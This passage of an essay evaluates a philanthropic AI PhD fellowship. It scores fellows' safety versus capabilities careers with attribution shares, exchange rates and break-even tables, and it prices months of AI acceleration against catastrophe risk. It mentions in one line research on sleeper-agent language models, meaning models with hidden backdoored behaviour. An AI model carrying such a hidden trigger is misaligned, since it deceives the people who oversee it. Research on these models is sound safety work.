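Open Philanthropy acted on a similar belief in 2023, when it offered grants for better tests of what AI agents could do. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, thought that faster AI progress was harmful, other things being equal, and that the tests would probably speed it up somewhat. She expected the benefits to outweigh this harm, partly because developers could agree to take precautions once tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of ability. She asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk whether the grants were a good idea. Of the 30 who replied,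 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Adam Gleave, one of the 2022 fellows, was torn but leaned positive. The survey is only modest evidence of agreement, because Cotra chose whom to ask and could see who gave each reply.

Coefficient Giving later reported that developers had used several of the resulting benchmarks to test frontier models before release. This is some evidence that the funding helped people understand the risks. It would be stronger evidence if a company had delayed a release or added a safeguard because of a test.

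People could test Bergal's claim in at least two ways:

- They could list the most useful safety results and identify the weakest model that would have made each one possible. Ethan Perez's work on sleeper agents, for example, needed a model that could write code. If researchers usually made such discoveries soon after suitable models appeared, earlier models probably brought the discoveries forward. If the discoveries took years of work that older models would have allowed, more time would have helped.
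- They could compare the dates of new laws, safety budgets and company policies with the dates of major AI advances. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction six months after ChatGPT came out, which fits Bergal's view. But one case is weak evidence, and a reaction can come sooner without being better.

Her comparison also removes both the warnings from the movement to reduce catastrophic risks and the acceleration that movement caused. But a funder could have supported Perez and Dan Hendrycks without supporting Brown.

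### The price of one month

A funder can state the price of acceleration as the change in the chance of catastrophe for each month that AI arrives sooner. If h more years of preparation would halve a risk of P per cent, losing one month adds on average:

(P ÷ 2) ÷ (12 · h) percentage points

This table subtracts Beckstead's estimate of the other extinction risks that AI would avoid. The first row uses his published example, and the others change his assumptions.

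| Risk from AI | Preparation needed to halve it | AI risk added per month | Other risk avoided per month | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.010 points | 0.014 points | −0.003 points |
| 10% | 20 years | 0.021 points | 0.014 points | +0.007 points |
| 10% | 2 years | 0.21 points | 0.014 points | +0.19 points |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.04 points | 0.014 points | +1.03 points |

Few people have published figures that allow this calculation. The sceptic in the debate about pausing would put the harm from faster progress near zero. Even if a one-year pause eliminated the whole 4% risk of catastrophe, each month of lost time would add only 0.33 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, and thinks two more years would halve it, would estimate about 1 percentage point a month.

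Even an extra 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk means about 800,000 more expected deaths among people now alive. But if getting medical advances a month earlier were worth the full 0.06 points, and only people now alive counted, acceleration would be beneficial in the first two rows and harmful in the last two.

The time needed to halve the risk matters as much as the risk itself. If the risk is 10%, shortening the halving time from 20 years to two makes a lost month ten times as harmful. Nobody has measured the halving time, and it probably changes as AI improves. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument about overhang should also multiply the added AI risk by 1 − g · v. For work on neglected methods, the result could be zero or negative.

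An estimate of the harm that counts only the risk of catastrophe also leaves out how good the future would be without one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* distinguishes reducing the chance of an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens. An extra month might let a government finish rules that prevent one company from controlling most of the economy, which could be worth a great deal even if the chance of a takeover stayed the same.

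## Scoring the fellowship under different rules

A funder that wants a single verdict on the fellowship can score each fellow and add up the results. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the total is weak evidence by itself, but the funder can easily check which guesses affect it most.

### One entry per fellow

Each fellow's entry is:

attribution share × share of work not replaced × size of contribution × value per unit

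The share not replaced is the part of the fellow's work that nobody else would soon have done. Size is the number of median researchers the fellow is worth. A unit of capabilities work is worth −1 point, assuming that faster AI is harmful, and a unit of safety work is worth the number of points set by the exchange rate.

Suppose the award accounts for 20% of a median safety researcher's career, and other people would have done half the work anyway. At an exchange rate of 5, the entry is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The fellowship's score is the sum of all 41 entries.

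One point is a small amount of harm. Under the middle estimate, a median capabilities researcher brings AI forward by about 35 minutes over five years. Someone who thinks faster AI is beneficial would make the capabilities entries positive too, and the fellowship's total score would then be unlikely to be negative.

A funder has to be careful not to count replacement twice. If it measures the size of a fellow's contribution by how much sooner AI advances arrived, that measure already accounts for what rivals would have done, so the funder should set the share not replaced to 1.

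### A worked example

The scoring here assumes that 15 fellows end up in safety, 6 end up in capabilities and the other 20 score zero. The capabilities figure is the two fellows known to work on capabilities plus four others whose profiles pointed that way. The safety figure is one less than the total of the ten known safety careers and the six other fellows whose profiles described work on safety, alignment or learning what people want.

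Assume also that one of the six is worth 100 median researchers and everyone else is worth one, that the exchange rate is 5, and that nobody else would have done any of the work.

| Assumption | Safety | Capabilities | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for attribution | 75 | 105 | −30 |
| Attribution of 20% for safety and 2% for capabilities | 15 | 2.1 | +12.9 |
| Attribution of 10% for both | 7.5 | 10.5 | −3 |
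| No adjustment, but one safety leader is also worth 100 | 570 | 105 | +465 |

Without adjusting for how much the award changed people's careers, the harm from the star outweighs the good from everyone in safety. If the award changed safety careers ten times as much as capabilities careers, the fellowship does more good than harm, and the harm shrinks to 2.1 points, or about 74 minutes of acceleration. If it changed both equally, the fellowship does more harm than good again, because reducing both sides by the same proportion can't change which is larger.

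In this example, the fellowship breaks even if the award changed safety careers 1.4 times as much as capabilities careers (105 ÷ 75), for instance 20% compared with about 14%. That is much easier to defend than a ratio of ten to one, but the evidence on attribution doesn't establish even that, because most of the fellows who went into safety were already heading there.

Average shares can also mislead, because the star supplies 100 of the 105 points on the capabilities side. If the award had no effect on the star and accounts for 10% of everyone else's career, safety scores 7.5 points and capabilities 0.5. A funder with only a day for this question should use it to find out how the award affected Noam Brown's career.

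Whether others would have done the work anyway can matter as much as attribution. Suppose rivals would soon have done 90% of the star's work, and other people would have done half of everyone else's. Safety then scores 37.5 and capabilities 12.5, with no adjustment for attribution.

It is hard to know who should count as 100 on the safety side. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and most of it by helping others understand AI and what is at stake. If so, a score measured in researchers could badly understate the impact of Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement on extinction risk.

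### Break-even rates for the known careers

The known careers are ten in safety and two in capabilities. If Brown counts as 100, everyone else counts as one, and each point of safety is worth five points of capabilities, then safety scores 50 and capabilities 101. That is a net loss of 51 before any adjustment for attribution.

Since nobody knows the exchange rate, it is more useful to calculate the rate at which the fellowship would break even:

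(capabilities attribution × capabilities size) ÷ (safety attribution × safety size)

If the true exchange rate is higher than this, the fellowship did more good than harm. The table again assumes that nobody else would have done the work.

| Careers counted | Equal attribution | 20% for safety, 2% for capabilities | Equal attribution, one safety fellow worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 safety, 2 capabilities, all median | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
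| 10 safety, 2 capabilities, Brown worth 100 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 safety, 2 capabilities, Brown and Aidan Gomez each worth 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 of each (counted by employer), Brown worth 100 | 17.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 safety, 6 capabilities (adding the clearest profiles), Brown worth 100 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Ryan Kidd estimated the exchange rate at 5 to 10. With equal attribution and Brown worth 100, the known careers break even at a rate just above that range. If the award changed safety careers ten times as much, or if one safety fellow is also worth 100, every break-even rate falls to 2 or below, and Kidd's estimate implies a net gain.

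But Kidd's range is for median researchers, and Brown could easily be worth more than 100 of them. If he were worth 1,000, the known careers would need a rate of about 100, assuming equal attribution.

Weighting people by job title can also change the sizes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis for the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, counts a professor as ten research scientists. Aditi Raghunathan and Zhijing Jin are both professors, so counting each as ten would raise the safety side from 10 to 28. With Brown at 100 and equal attribution, the break-even rate would then fall from 10.1 to 3.6.

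### What the points cost

A positive score isn't enough to justify spending $8.7 million on the fellowship, because the money could have paid for something else. In the worked example's 12.9-point case, the gain after subtracting harm equals about 2.6 extra median safety careers, worth 5 points each. Each of those careers cost nearly $3.4 million.

If each career lasts 30 years, the fellowship bought about 77 years of research at $113,000 each. That looks cheap, since the center's analysis assumes a year of a talented research scientist's time costs $500,000.

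But the analysis also treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early researchers can shape a field while it is still small. If the fellows' careers begin five years after the award, each 30-year career is worth only about 1.6 years of research done today. The price rises to about $2.1 million per year of today's research, roughly four times the cost of paying the scientist.

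These discounts can outweigh everything else in such a model. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, had a budget of $9 million, close to what Open Philanthropy spent on its fellows. The analysis first credited it with 3,100 *quality-adjusted research years*, meaning years of research weighted by ability and relevance to safety. Discounts for delay, lower productivity early in a career and people leaving AI reduced that figure to 43.

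A funder could reasonably reject the 20% discount. According to the analysis itself, its inputs are first-pass guesses, and the most useful safety research may need more advanced models, which would make later work more valuable.

### Four ways to keep score

These scores use the same assumptions as before, with Brown worth 100 in the right-hand column. Headcounts are in people, and the other figures are in points.

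| Rule | Worked example | Known careers |
|---|---|---|
| Count only successes | +75 | +50 |
| Count heads | +9 | +8 |
| Count everyone at full value | −30 | −51 |
| Count only what the grant changed (20% and 2%) | +12.9 | +8 |

Counting only successes rewards a funder for backing ambitious people, whatever they might do. The funder can raise its score by making more awards and losing touch with anyone who leaves safety. In its 2016 case for hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy suspected that a few enormous successes would make up for many failed projects. Those successes might not make up for harmful projects, however.

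The center's model has a version of this problem. Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. That gives an expected 1.16 years of safety research per student, or 11.6 in total. Without it, the students would do AI research of little relevance to safety, which the model values at zero.

If that other research were capabilities work, each year of it would be worth −0.2 at an exchange rate of 5. The programme would then deserve a score of 13.9, because it would also have taken people out of capabilities. So setting harm at zero underrates programmes that draw people away from capabilities, as well as overrating those that send people there.

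Counting each fellow once gives Brown the same weight as someone who spent a few years slightly improving an image generator. A funder could score well under this rule by choosing students with modest prospects and very predictable plans. It could also choose whichever definition of safety gave the better score. For this fellowship, classifying fellows by their employer instead of their work turns a lead of ten to two into a tie.

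Counting everyone at full value rewards a funder for choosing people who will do valuable work, even if the award doesn't help them do it. A funder could give $1,000 to ten established safety researchers and claim another 50 points. It could also avoid losing 100 points by rejecting Brown, although he might then do the same work with other funding.

Of these rules, only counting what the grant changed tests whether the world would have been better off without the fellowship. It rewards a funder for finding people whom the money and the company of other fellows would affect. But nobody can observe what share of an outcome is due to the grant, so this is also the easiest rule to cheat. A funder that likes its programme can attribute 20% of the successes and 2% of the harms to the grant, and nobody can prove it wrong. The estimates would be more credible if the funder made both in the same way,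 before it knew how the careers had turned out.

### Judging the decision and judging the outcome

A good decision can have a bad outcome. Suppose that in 2018 Open Philanthropy had expected 15 safety careers and six in capabilities, and thought each person had a 5% chance of being worth 100 median researchers. Each person's expected size would have been about 6 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100). At an exchange rate of 5 and with no adjustment for attribution, the expected score would have been about 446 for safety and about 36 for capabilities.

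Funding the fellowship would have looked like an excellent decision, but if the only star then worked on capabilities, the outcome would still be the loss of 30 in the worked example.

However, giving every fellow the same 5% chance ignores what Open Philanthropy knew. Brown had already built Libratus and Gomez had co-written the Transformer paper, so each was much more likely than an average student to become a leading capabilities researcher. To judge the decision fairly, a funder should deduct more for them than for the other fellows, though much less than it would if it knew about o1.

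Open Philanthropy also decided whether to fund each of the five classes separately, with more information each time. The first two classes cost about $3.6 million and included one known career in safety (Raghunathan's) and two in capabilities. The last three cost about $5.1 million and included nine known careers in safety and none in capabilities. On this evidence, continuing the fellowship after 2019 looks like a better decision than starting it.

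The comparison may make the later classes look too good. Cody Coleman and Jared Quincy Davis, from the classes of 2020 and 2021, were doing capabilities research when they won their awards, and it is unclear where they went afterwards. Six of the nine safety careers come from the 2022 class, whose members mostly had clear safety plans already, so the award may have had little effect on them.

The funder's guidance separates a grant's outcome from what investigators should learn from it. Coefficient Giving defines impact as a grant having made the world better "(or worse)", but it tells investigators that they shouldn't necessarily change how they give if a grant with a 50% chance of working fails. That is right if they estimated the risk in advance. But if nobody estimated the chance that a fellow would speed up AI, Brown's career should change how they assess the next fellowship, even if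 the original decision was reasonable.

### What a funder can do next time

A funder can write down its expected losses before it makes an award. For a student like Gomez, it might record an 80% chance of a capabilities career and, if that happens, a 10% chance of being worth 100 median researchers. The expected loss would be about 8.7 points before attribution. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd made a similar estimate for a whole programme, judging it very unlikely that MATS would produce even one to five median capabilities researchers per round.

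This would be a small addition to what the funder already does. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, and staff often consider how much damage a grant could do if it were badly misguided. They also forecast the odds of success and check those forecasts later. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes rough estimates, both forward- and backward-looking.

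The main drawback is the staff time required, perhaps half an hour for each finalist. Chen (2026) quotes a comment in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting, so a funder might get a useful second opinion cheaply. The forecasts could also cause embarrassment, because most students would dislike learning that a funder had predicted they would do harm.

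Staff may also be reluctant to record harm. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the Long-Term Future Fund scores applications from −5 to +5 and approves those that average above a threshold, most recently 2.9. A negative score is supposed to mean the grant would do more harm than good. But one of the fund's managers says they usually give a low positive score to a grant they only weakly suspect is harmful, so that more confident colleagues can outvote them. That may be a sensible way to vote, but it makes the scores a poor record of expected harm.

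Choosing students by their stated plans would prevent some harm but also lose some good. Among the 12 fellows with known careers, a funder that required a clear safety plan would have rejected Brown, Gomez, Ethan Perez and Usman Anwar. If Brown is worth 100 and attribution is 20% for safety and 2% for capabilities, that rule would have prevented 2 points of harm and lost 2 points of safety work. If Perez is also worth 100, the loss rises to 101 points. If attribution is 10% for both and Perez is worth one, the rule would have prevented about 10 points of harm and lost 1 point of safety work. The four places could also have gone to other students.

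A funder could also select for need. The Future of Life Institute offers its fellowship to existing PhD students only if they would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety, whereas Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding. The institute's rule should raise the attribution share, but it could exclude strong students because other funders already support them. Hendrycks, for example, also held a National Science Foundation fellowship.

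Conditions on later jobs, such as the institute's requirement to donate half of one's pay, might prevent more harm but could deter strong applicants. In the worked example with shares of 20% and 2%, the harm totals 2.1 points and each median safety career adds 1, so a condition that prevented all the harm would not be worthwhile if it drove away three or more future safety researchers. With both shares at 10%, it would be worthwhile even if it drove away all 15.

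There is little evidence on how many people such a condition deters. The institute lists eight PhD fellows from 2022, five of whom also won Open Philanthropy's award, so a fellowship restricted to safety research can attract very strong students. It lists only two or three from each year since. The condition on jobs might have deterred people, but a smaller budget or stricter selection could also explain the fall.

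Milder conditions would probably deter fewer people. The institute's fellowship has required students to work on existential safety and to have an adviser who would support that work, which limits their research during the PhD but not their later jobs. MATS asks participants, one month into the main phase, for a plan explaining the threat they want to address and how their project would help. A PhD funder could ask for a similar plan every year and pay for two years at a time. But students would have less security and might write whatever would keep them funded.

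A funder could also make safety careers easier to continue. A commenter on Asya Bergal's post suggested insurance for people who try to start a field-building project, fail and can't find another decent job. It would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, though the commenter expected most people to need only a few months. A version for fellows leaving their PhDs would cost at most $300,000 per fellow, which is more than the average fellow cost Open Philanthropy. This insurance would give graduates an alternative to a laboratory job without punishing those who took one.

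Tracking the careers of rejected applicants would improve the attribution shares. The application form could ask for consent, which would avoid using old applications for a new purpose. If tracing and classifying a career takes an hour, 120 rejected applicants would take one person about three weeks. Some applicants might refuse, and they could easily differ from those who agree.

Finally, a funder could publish the whole account, including the attribution shares and exchange rate. An outsider should probably do the scoring. Chen suspects that some major safety funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies Good Ventures, have much of their money invested in AI. If so, they could gain financially from the progress that the account would record as harm.

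Publishing the scores could make fellows feel that their funder was condemning their careers, and future applicants might choose a funder that doesn't publish them. Reporting only group totals would protect most fellows but not Brown, because anyone who knew the fellowship could guess whose career accounted for nearly all of the capabilities total.
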